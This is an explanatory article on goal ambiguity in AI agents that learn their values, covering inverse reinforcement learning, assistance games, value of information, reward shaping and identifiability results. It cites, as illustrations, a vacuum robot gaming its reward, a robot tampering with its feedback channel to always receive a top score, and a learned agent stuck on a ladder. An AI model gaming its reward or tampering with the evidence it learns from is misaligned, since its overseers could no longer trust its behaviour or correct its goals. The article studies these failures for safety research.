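# Goal ambiguity in agents that learn what to value

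## What it means for an agent to learn its goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers usually fix the goal in advance, but in value learning the agent starts out uncertain what its goal is and infers it from evidence, such as scores that a person gives it, the person's behaviour, or the person's answers to questions. The evidence rarely singles out one goal. Goal ambiguity occurs when several goals fit everything the agent has observed but call for different actions.

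The main reason for letting an agent learn its goal is that people write goals down badly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) retell a textbook case in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A robot that was still learning its goal could in principle discover from its owner's reaction that the owner didn't want this.

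### A robot in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot clears up the kitchen after dinner. The *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, such as where the plates are, which are dirty, and whether the dishwasher works. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot an action for every situation it can meet. A *reward function* scores individual states or actions, and the robot adds up the scores over time, usually discounting later rewards so that they count for less. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible course of events according to how good it is. Adding up rewards produces one kind of utility function, but a utility function can also score a pattern that no single moment shows, such as whether the robot treated every family member alike over a month.

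An agent need not contain its utility function, though some agents store an explicit copy. The 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* places the function outside both the agent and its environment, where it defines the problem the designer has to solve. A value learner stores guesses about its utility function and assigns a probability to each.

Suppose the robot considers two possible utility functions for its owner, one that values clear counters and one that values clean dishes. Its *prior* belief, before any evidence, is 50 per cent for each. One evening, just before guests arrive, the owner shoves a dirty pan into a cupboard. The robot expects owners who care about clear counters to do this on 30 evenings in 100, and owners who care about clean dishes to do it on 20. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence and rescales the results so they sum to one.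 The *posterior* belief is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60 per cent, for clear counters and 40 per cent for clean dishes.

### Where the evidence comes from

The owner could score each evening from 0 to 10 on a phone. Learning from such a signal is *reinforcement learning*, and in its standard form the agent looks for the policy that brings in the most reward, whatever the score measures. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the score as evidence about the utility function. Their agent starts with a prior over utility functions. When it receives a reward r in a state s, it discards every function that gives s a number other than r and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the owner gives tonight's kitchen an 8, the agent discards every function that gives it a 7, but keeps all those that give it an 8, even if they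 give different values to a kitchen the robot has never seen. In present-day systems, the score often comes from something learned or written beforehand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, describes reward functions for a coding agent that developers derive from human ratings, a written constitution of good conduct, or a mixture of the two.

A robot can also learn by watching, using *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. In the setting described in Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), the data are a log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. Economists have the same problem when they try to recover workers' preferences from the jobs the workers accept. The inference needs an assumption that links behaviour to reward, usually that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Even under that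 assumption, a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They used heuristics to pick one function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents the remaining uncertainty.

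A robot can learn only so much by watching a person. Someone who makes coffee efficiently does not show an onlooker where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has sat too long on the hot plate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the person teach and the robot ask, in a model that researchers now call an *assistance game*. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a parameter θ that fixes the reward function. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and robot observe the state, act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. This way, the robot learns that its owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

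*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with training on human feedback. In an assistance game, the assistant's performance depends on the true reward, so it gains nothing by merely looking good to the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

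### When several goals fit

For a month the dishwasher works, and the robot washes all the dishes, puts them away, and gets a 9 every night. Then the dishwasher breaks. The month of 9s supports either shutting the dirty dishes in a cupboard or washing them by hand and leaving the counter covered with drying plates until morning.

A *candidate model* combines a utility or reward function with an account of how evidence about that function arises, and together they must fit what the agent has observed. The account is part of the model because the same goal can produce the same scores in different ways. An owner who cares about clean dishes might inspect them before scoring, or might only glance at the counter. Both models fit the nines, but if the owner only glances at the counter, the agent would learn little about the dishes from a 9 tomorrow.

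The *information channel* is the physical process that carries evidence about the goal to the agent, here the owner's glance, the phone and the wireless link. Everitt and Hutter model the channel as a function that takes the score the person emits and returns the score the agent receives. While the channel is intact, the two scores are the same. If the robot altered the phone so that it always sent a 10, the function would return 10 whatever the owner thought.

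*Goal ambiguity* occurs when two or more candidate models of the goal fit the evidence but differ on which action is best. An agent can be uncertain about its goal without facing this problem. While the dishwasher worked, the robot could have been wholly unsure what the owner cared about and still acted well, because washing the dishes and putting them away was best under every candidate model. In much of the literature, the candidates are a *distal model*, in which the goal is the state of the world that causes the signal, and a *proximal model*, in which the goal is the signal itself as it reaches the agent.

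*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept closely related to goal ambiguity, from the developer's side. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. A rival function diverges substantially from the intended one if, under some condition, such as a broken dishwasher, every policy that is optimal for the rival does very badly by the intended function.

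Uncertainty about a goal differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world. A robot can find out whether a cupboard is full by opening it, but it may know the position and condition of every plate and still not know which of two kitchens is better, and looking more closely at the plates will not help. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) similarly distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values, and they include people who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they work out that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. The kitchen's owner may likewise never have thought about dirty plates in a cupboard, in which case the preference the robot is trying to learn does not exist yet.

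The vacuum robot has a single, wrong reward function and no doubt about it, so it doesn't face goal ambiguity either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models this case as an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a proxy for the reward its designers care about. Learning more about the environment helps such an agent earn more proxy reward but gives it no reason to doubt the proxy. Under goal ambiguity, the right function may still be among the candidates, and further evidence could favour it.

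Vague instructions overlap with goal ambiguity but are not the same thing. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. The traveller can usually clear up this vague wording in a sentence, and it does no harm if one flight is the cheapest, the fastest and the best timed. Goal ambiguity can arise without vague wording, as it did when a precise score of 9 out of 10 left the robot with two candidates for its goal.

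### What an answer is worth

The robot could message the owner before choosing between the cupboard and the sink. Whether it should do so depends on the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose the robot's options score as follows under the two candidates.

| Option | If the owner cares about clear counters (60%) | If the owner cares about clean dishes (40%) | Expected utility |
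|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the dishes | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Wash by hand | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |

If the robot must act at once, it should wash by hand, which has an expected score of 6.4, even though hiding is best under the more likely candidate. If it asks and can trust the reply, it will pick the right option whichever candidate is true and score 10. The value of the information is therefore 10 − 6.4 = 3.6, and the robot should ask as long as disturbing the owner lowers the score by less than that. If the reply is right only 80% of the time, whichever candidate is true, acting on it has an expected score of 8.48, and the value of asking falls to 2.08.

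If washing by hand instead scored 10 on both candidates, a trustworthy reply would still remove all of the robot's uncertainty about the goal, but it would be worth nothing, because the robot would wash by hand regardless. Some systems overlook this difference between reducing uncertainty and improving a decision. The kitchen robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) rates a question by how far it reduces uncertainty about the person's goal. Asking whether a dish should be warm or chilled rates well because it separates oatmeal from parfait. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that such a measure can favour questions whose answers make no difference to the task.

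Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant on a language model that estimates the value of information directly. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often calculated that asking first would gain nothing. A language model played the user and was given the true intent, so the results are weak evidence about people who misreport what they want. Dong and colleagues tested a similar rule on a mixed guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a small penalty per question, their agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best rival that asked until its confidence passed a hand-tuned threshold. A fixed threshold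 cannot adjust for the stakes, which were ten times higher for a diagnosis than for an animal.

The underlying theorem, which I. J. Good published in 1967, is that free information cannot lower a decision maker's expected utility. London and Mohseni note that this guarantee holds only if the information is free and the agent's actions do not affect the facts in question. A second player complicates the guarantee further. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes take an action that leaves the human with less information.

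### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, built the worth of learning into the definition of an agent. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_H P(H | h, a) × ( Σ_U P(U | H) × U(H) )

- h is the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done.
- H is a complete history, which extends h to the end of the agent's run and includes its own later actions.
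- P(H | h, a) is the probability that events will follow H if the agent takes action a now.
- U is one utility function from the pool, and U(H) is the score it gives to H.
- P(U | H) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything in H.

The inner sum scores one possible future by averaging its utility under every function in the pool, weighted by each function's probability. The outer sum averages these scores over possible futures.

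The weights depend on H, the whole future history, and not on h. A post on the forum LessWrong, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates this rule with a drone that must deliver a sandwich either to its owner's workplace or to the owner's home. In the kitchen example, suppose the robot asks, hears that the owner cares about clean dishes, and washes by hand. This future is worth 10 under the beliefs the robot will hold at that point, but 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 under its present beliefs, which is exactly what washing without asking is worth. An agent that applied its present weights to every future would therefore never give up any value to get an answer.

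Dewey's formula does not specify the weights P(U | H). Everitt and Hutter, comparing ways to control an agent, say that the designer of a value learner has to supply these weights instead of a utility function. Most of the trouble with learned goals comes from these weights, which raise three questions.

One question is why many candidate utility functions keep a sizeable weight however much evidence arrives. Another is whether the agent benefits from influencing the channel that supplies its evidence. H includes the agent's own actions, so an agent that can change what it will observe can also change which utility function its future evidence supports. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out conditions under which this becomes a problem for some kinds of agent, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

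Dewey proposes that an agent still learning its goal should act on an average of the possible utility functions. But an average makes sense only if a 10 from one function means as much as a 10 from another, and someone has to decide that it does.

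## Why even perfectly rational behaviour fits many reward functions

A robot often cannot settle the weights in Dewey's rule by watching a person, even if it can watch for as long as it likes and knows where every action leads. This is true even if the person always does what is best by their own reward function, or departs from that only through random noise of a known size. Real people also make systematic mistakes, which add to the ambiguity.

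### Zero always fits

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero in every state makes every behaviour optimal. A person with that reward function has nothing to gain or lose, so nothing they do can be a mistake. The same conclusion follows from their general test for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

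(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

- P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person follows π, and P_a is the same table when the person takes action a.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay.
- I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onwards by following π.

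In words, the person can never do better by taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero, so every policy passes the test.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward of zero everywhere still fits a person's behaviour after any number of experiments. They add that a learner guaranteed to recognise an indifferent person would have to misjudge some people who do have goals, because an indifferent person may behave exactly like someone with a goal. They therefore let the learner give any answer when the true reward is constant, and judge it only on the other cases.

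Ruling out the reward function that is zero everywhere does little by itself, because any behaviour also fits a function that assigns 1 to whatever the person was seen to do and 0 to anything else. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but this heuristic for choosing among the candidates gives no evidence about which one is true.

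### What random noise reveals

A person who sometimes makes mistakes is easier to learn from than one who never does. In the usual model of noise, the probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the total value of taking the action, including everything that follows from it, and λ sets the amount of noise. Better actions are more likely, but even bad ones are possible.

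Economists explain this noise by assuming that the person chooses optimally given momentary shifts in taste that the observer can't see. Computer scientists assume instead that the person gets a small bonus for varying their behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable settings, the two accounts predict identical choices, so no record of behaviour could be evidence for one over the other.

Either way, the frequencies show how strongly the person prefers one action to another. Someone with a reward of zero would choose at random, so consistently favouring one action rules out a reward of zero. The scale of the reward also matters, since doubling every reward makes the choices more consistent. But this only helps an observer who knows λ, because halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*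 (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the common practice of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in units of noise. The scale still matters when an agent averages over candidate reward functions, as Dewey proposes.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal, as long as the constant also applies after the task is over, because every course of action then gains the same amount.

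### Potential shaping

A less obvious change also leaves behaviour as it was. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and E takes the average over the states that might come next. This is *potential shaping*. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies.

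It works like a loan. On entering a state, the person receives that state's potential, and on leaving it they pay the same potential back. Discounting makes the two amounts match exactly. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. The last uncancelled term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The person cannot change where they started, so shaping changes the value of every course of action by the same amount.

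Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for noisily optimal behaviour in one known environment, shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. Their theorem starts from the observed policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function produces π while making v the person's value function, meaning the total they can expect from each state onwards:

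r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The observer knows π but can choose v freely, and any two reward functions built from different choices of v differ by a shaping term. For example, with 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 50 numbers. The observed choice probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they provide only 4 independent numbers per state, or 40 in all. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state's value of v. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) has since extended results of this kind from finite to continuous states and actions.

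If v is zero everywhere, the resulting member of the family is a reward function in which the reward for each action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it, and they have no need to look ahead. Under this reward function, someone walking to the dentist is rewarded for each turn of the route but gains nothing by arriving.

The ambiguity is even greater if the person never makes mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that perfectly optimal behaviour is compatible with any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in every state, even if it greatly changes how much better they are than the other actions.

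### Food or the left lever

A mouse is in a box with two levers. The left lever gives access to a tray of food and the right lever to an empty tray. After visiting a tray, the mouse leaves the box and the trial ends. Suppose the mouse wants food, so being at the full tray is worth 10 and everything else 0. With γ = 0.9, pressing left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the food comes one step later, and pressing right is worth 0. With λ = 3, the mouse presses left with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95 per cent.

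We can shape this reward by giving the full tray a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. Pressing left then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and being at the full tray earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Under the new reward function, the mouse likes pressing the left lever and doesn't care about food. Pressing left is still worth 9 and pressing right is still worth 0, so the mouse still presses left 95 per cent of the time, and even a million trials would not favour one reward function over the other.

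The two reward functions lead to different behaviour once the experimenter swaps the levers and the mouse learns the new arrangement. A mouse that wants food will now press right, while a mouse that likes pressing left will keep pressing left. The reward functions are shaped versions of each other only while the left lever leads to food, because the term E[Φ(s′)] depends on where an action leads.

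Swapping the levers still leaves some ambiguity about what the mouse values. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. The mouse's choice of tray is ambiguous in a similar way. If we give both trays a potential of 10, the mouse earns 9 for being at the levers, 0 at the full tray and −10 at the empty one. This mouse goes to the full tray because it dislikes the empty one. It behaves like the food-loving mouse under either wiring, but would behave differently if the experimenter let it wait at the levers without pressing.

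| What the mouse wants | Original box | Levers swapped | Original box, waiting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (10 at the full tray) | Presses left | Presses right | Presses left |
| Pressing left (9 per press) | Presses left | Presses left | Presses left |
| Being at the levers (9), and not being at the empty tray (−10) | Presses left | Presses right | Keeps waiting |

(The table gives each mouse's most frequent choice.)

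### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity according to whether observing behaviour in a new environment could reduce it. *Representational* ambiguity cannot be reduced this way. It includes the zero reward, which always fits, and changes of unit and starting point. In their setting, where rewards depend only on the state, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, so Amin and Singh regard them as representing the same incentives. The remaining ambiguity is *experimental*, where candidate rewards agree in the environments observed so far but would disagree in some other one.

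In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find another square, y, slightly rewarding and pass through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The observed paths fit both explanations. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find out that y is rewarding, and then that the agent prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

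Whether changing the environment can reveal shaping depends on what the reward is allowed to depend on. If it can depend on the state an action leads to, the shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the actual next state. This term preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, so no change to the maze would reveal it. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, as in the box, shaping builds the maze's original transitions into a fixed table of numbers, and changing those transitions can reveal the difference.

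Amin and Singh also worked out how few experiments could be enough if the experimenter had complete control over where actions lead. The experimenter finds the best state by having the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, and finds the worst in the same way. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, repeatedly halving the range of possible odds until the agent is indifferent. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of one per cent, fewer than 30 experiments are needed.

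Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has that much control over a person's surroundings. They also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter used a single maze, the best of many standard methods misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. The experimenter could recover the rewards effectively by choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible.

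### Two environments or two discount rates

Identifying the reward does not require complete control. Cao and colleagues considered two noisily optimal agents that share a reward function but act in different environments or discount the future at different rates. If the environments or discount rates differ enough, the two agents' behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant.

The box shows that patience matters because the discount rate affects the value of a means to a later reward but not the value of an immediate one. Suppose a second mouse has the same tastes as the first but discounts the future much more steeply, with γ = 0.25. If both mice want food, pressing left is worth only 2.5 to the second mouse, which presses left about 70 per cent of the time. If both like pressing left, the pleasure is immediate, so the second mouse still presses left 95 per cent of the time.

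The precise condition is easiest to understand as restated in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Identification fails if shaping the true reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same function. Giving both trays a potential of 10 does this in the two versions of the box, so swapping the levers does not reveal the mouse that likes the levers. Observing an impatient mouse would not rule out that candidate either. Identification usually works better in larger environments, because the condition involves one equation for every pair of state and action but only two unknowns for every state. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 equations in 20 unknowns.

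Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem of that size. They first gave an algorithm the exact policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95. From six different starting points, the algorithm found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true rewards. When they added the policy of a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

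The theorem is hard to apply, though, because the observer has to find two agents who want exactly the same thing and know how patient each of them is. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as given, because choices do not reveal it without further assumptions. The two situations must also differ substantially. If they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward.

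Later research has examined how much variety is enough to identify a reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but differ in their surroundings and discount rates. A learned reward may carry over to new environments even if the data don't fully identify it. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a 2022 proof that this happens when the transition tables of the observed environments are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

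The choice of environments can matter as much as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. Adding demonstrators can also help, even if they are imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the learner knows how far from optimal each demonstrator is, adding one never enlarges the set of rewards that fit, and it gives an exact condition for when the set shrinks.

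When no second environment is available, researchers often make assumptions to narrow down the possible reward functions. They may allow only rewards that depend on the state. This rules out the explanation that the mouse likes pressing left, since that reward is attached to an action, but not the explanation that it likes being at the levers. Cao and colleagues show that such ambiguity arises when one group of states always leads to another group that can't be reached in any other way, as the levers always lead to the trays. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action at zero, which is reasonable if that action is a neutral way of opting out. Shehab and colleagues, who let rewards change over time, look for the reward function that changes least often or uses the fewest features. All of these methods return a single answer, but if the assumption is wrong, the answer will be wrong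 too, and researchers won't be able to detect the error from the observed behaviour.

### When the ambiguity does harm

An engineer may not need the true reward function. Skalse and colleagues make this precise. Let f(R) be the data that reward function R would produce if the observer could collect an unlimited amount, and let g(R) be what the engineer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

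If a robot will press levers for the mouse in the original box, it can safely assume either that the mouse wants food or that it wants to press left, because the robot should press left in both cases. The engineer can also safely compare two policies in that box. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that differences in value between policies can be recovered without identifying the reward, since shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount. They get the right differences even when they use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities in place of the reward. The ambiguity becomes harmful when the robot has to work in a box with the levers swapped, or when an observer wants to know whether the mouse would be happier with more food.

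Skalse and colleagues find that most of the common kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. One exception is comparisons between pairs of outcomes in which the better one is always chosen. These comparisons show how the outcomes rank but not how much better one is than another, which is needed to decide whether a gamble is worth taking.

Moving to a new environment is much riskier. Suppose the reward can depend on what an action leads to. In the original box, pressing the left lever never leads to the empty tray, so the reward for that combination could be −1,000 or +1,000 without affecting behaviour. Once the levers are swapped, this arbitrary number determines what the robot does. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for many kinds of data, if an action's consequences differ between the old and new environments, the learned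 reward for that action could average out to any number. This is a worst case, and it depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. A learner with good default assumptions might do better in practice, but the data would not guarantee this.

### Means mistaken for ends

A robot that needs to know the reward itself can learn from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the clips may begin anywhere and people choose the better one with a known amount of noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The comparisons also expose shaping, which adds reward at one step and takes it back later, because a clip can end before the reward is taken back. A viewer who compared a clip of the mouse pressing the lever with a clip of it at the food tray would reveal which of the two is rewarding.

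The proof assumes that viewers count only the reward inside the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that people also count what they expect afterwards. In its example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to health.

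Marklund and colleagues model a viewer who scores a clip by summing its rewards and adding the value of its final state. A standard learner that assumes viewers count only the rewards will misinterpret this viewer's comparisons between clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip shows a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so a state that only leads to something good gets a high reward of its own. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

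This mistake can produce the worst possible behaviour even though it rewards progress towards the goal, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0, which it can leave only with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an instrumental state worth −1, where it can stay or go on to a terminal state worth a large amount M. After the terminal state, it returns to the common state.

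If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, a full circuit earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to this result once M is large enough and ε small enough. The danger is greatest where the agent can reach its true goal only rarely but can return to some unrewarding state on the way as often as it likes.

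The same pattern appeared in a 2018 experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The agent had learned its reward from people, and that reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder. The trained agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level.

Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it doesn't create this trap. An agent that stays in a state with potential Φ receives γΦ − Φ at each step, which is a small loss if Φ is positive. The agent on the ladder, by contrast, kept being rewarded for as long as it stayed in a promising position.

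## Why human error makes the ambiguity deeper

To infer a person's goal from their behaviour, an observer has to know how goals produce behaviour. The results on shaping assume the observer knows this, but people make systematic mistakes, such as putting off unpleasant tasks or repeatedly overlooking the same kind of danger. If the observer doesn't know which actions are mistakes, the person's goal is ambiguous in a further way, and watching them in new environments may not resolve it.

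### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is the map that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases and limitations. If π is the person's policy, a pair (p, R) fits when

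p(R) = π

The observer in their model has every advantage. It knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so further watching would teach it nothing.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) that produces it whatever reward function it receives. Until the observer rules out some planners, behaviour gives no evidence about the goal, and a robot acting on the person's behalf cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

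Suppose a chess player called Vera castles in one position, which is a good move. In another, she captures a pawn with her queen and loses the queen to a bishop on the far side of the board. Most spectators would say that Vera wants to win and overlooked the bishop. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy, including hers.

- The indifferent planner, p_π, produces Vera's actual moves from any reward function. It fits with a reward of zero everywhere.
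- The greedy planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever move Vera makes and 0 to every other move.
- The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. It fits with −R_π, which gives −1 to whatever move Vera makes and 0 to every other move.

Reversing the spectators' explanation produces another pair. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats R the way p would treat −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same behaviour as applying p to R.

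| Pair | What Vera wants | How she chooses | Castling | Taking the pawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | To win | Looks for winning moves but overlooks distant bishops | Good move | Mistake |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Makes these moves regardless | Neither | Neither |
| (p_g, R_π) | To make exactly these moves | Takes the highest immediate reward | Good move | Good move |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly these moves | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Mistake | Mistake |
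| (−p, −R) | To lose | Looks for winning moves but overlooks distant bishops | Mistake | Good move, by accident |

A robot that advises Vera would act differently depending on which of these explanations is right. If she wants to win, it should warn her about the bishop. If she wants to make exactly the moves she makes, it should leave her alone, and if she wants to lose, it should suggest worse moves.

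Swapping the levers helped reveal what the mouse wanted only because the experimenter already knew how the mouse turned rewards into actions. Showing Vera a third position would not distinguish between the explanations in the table. Each reproduces her complete policy, so they all predict the same move in any position she could face.

### Why preferring the simplest explanation may not help

Scientists also face endless rival explanations of their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that "Vera wants to win but misses things" only sounds simpler than a reward function that lists her moves one by one. They measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

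Suppose the shortest program for Vera's complete policy is a million bits long. No planner-reward pair that fits her policy can be much shorter, because any such pair becomes a program for the policy once you add a brief instruction to apply the planner to the reward. But the degenerate pairs need barely more than a million bits. A program for R_π can run the policy program and return 1 if a move matches its output, and the greedy planner needs only an instruction to pick the move with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit, whatever the true explanation is.

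If (p, R) is a short explanation of Vera's play, the reversed pair (−p, −R) is also an explanation and is about as simple. An instruction to take the lowest number is no longer than one to take the highest, and a rule that scores a win as −1 and a loss as +1 is no longer than the usual rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann establish some of these claims more firmly than others. They prove that any reward function fits any policy and that the three degenerate pairs fit. They prove both claims about simplicity only for programming languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or applying a planner to a reward. They call the general versions, which refer to any "reasonable" language, semi-formal. Complexity depends on the language, and someone could invent one in which the program for the correct explanation of Vera is the single character 0. Switching languages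 changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

They also sketched a proof that measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length would not exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude them, but probably not mixtures, such as a Vera who is indifferent in half of all positions and greedy in the other half.

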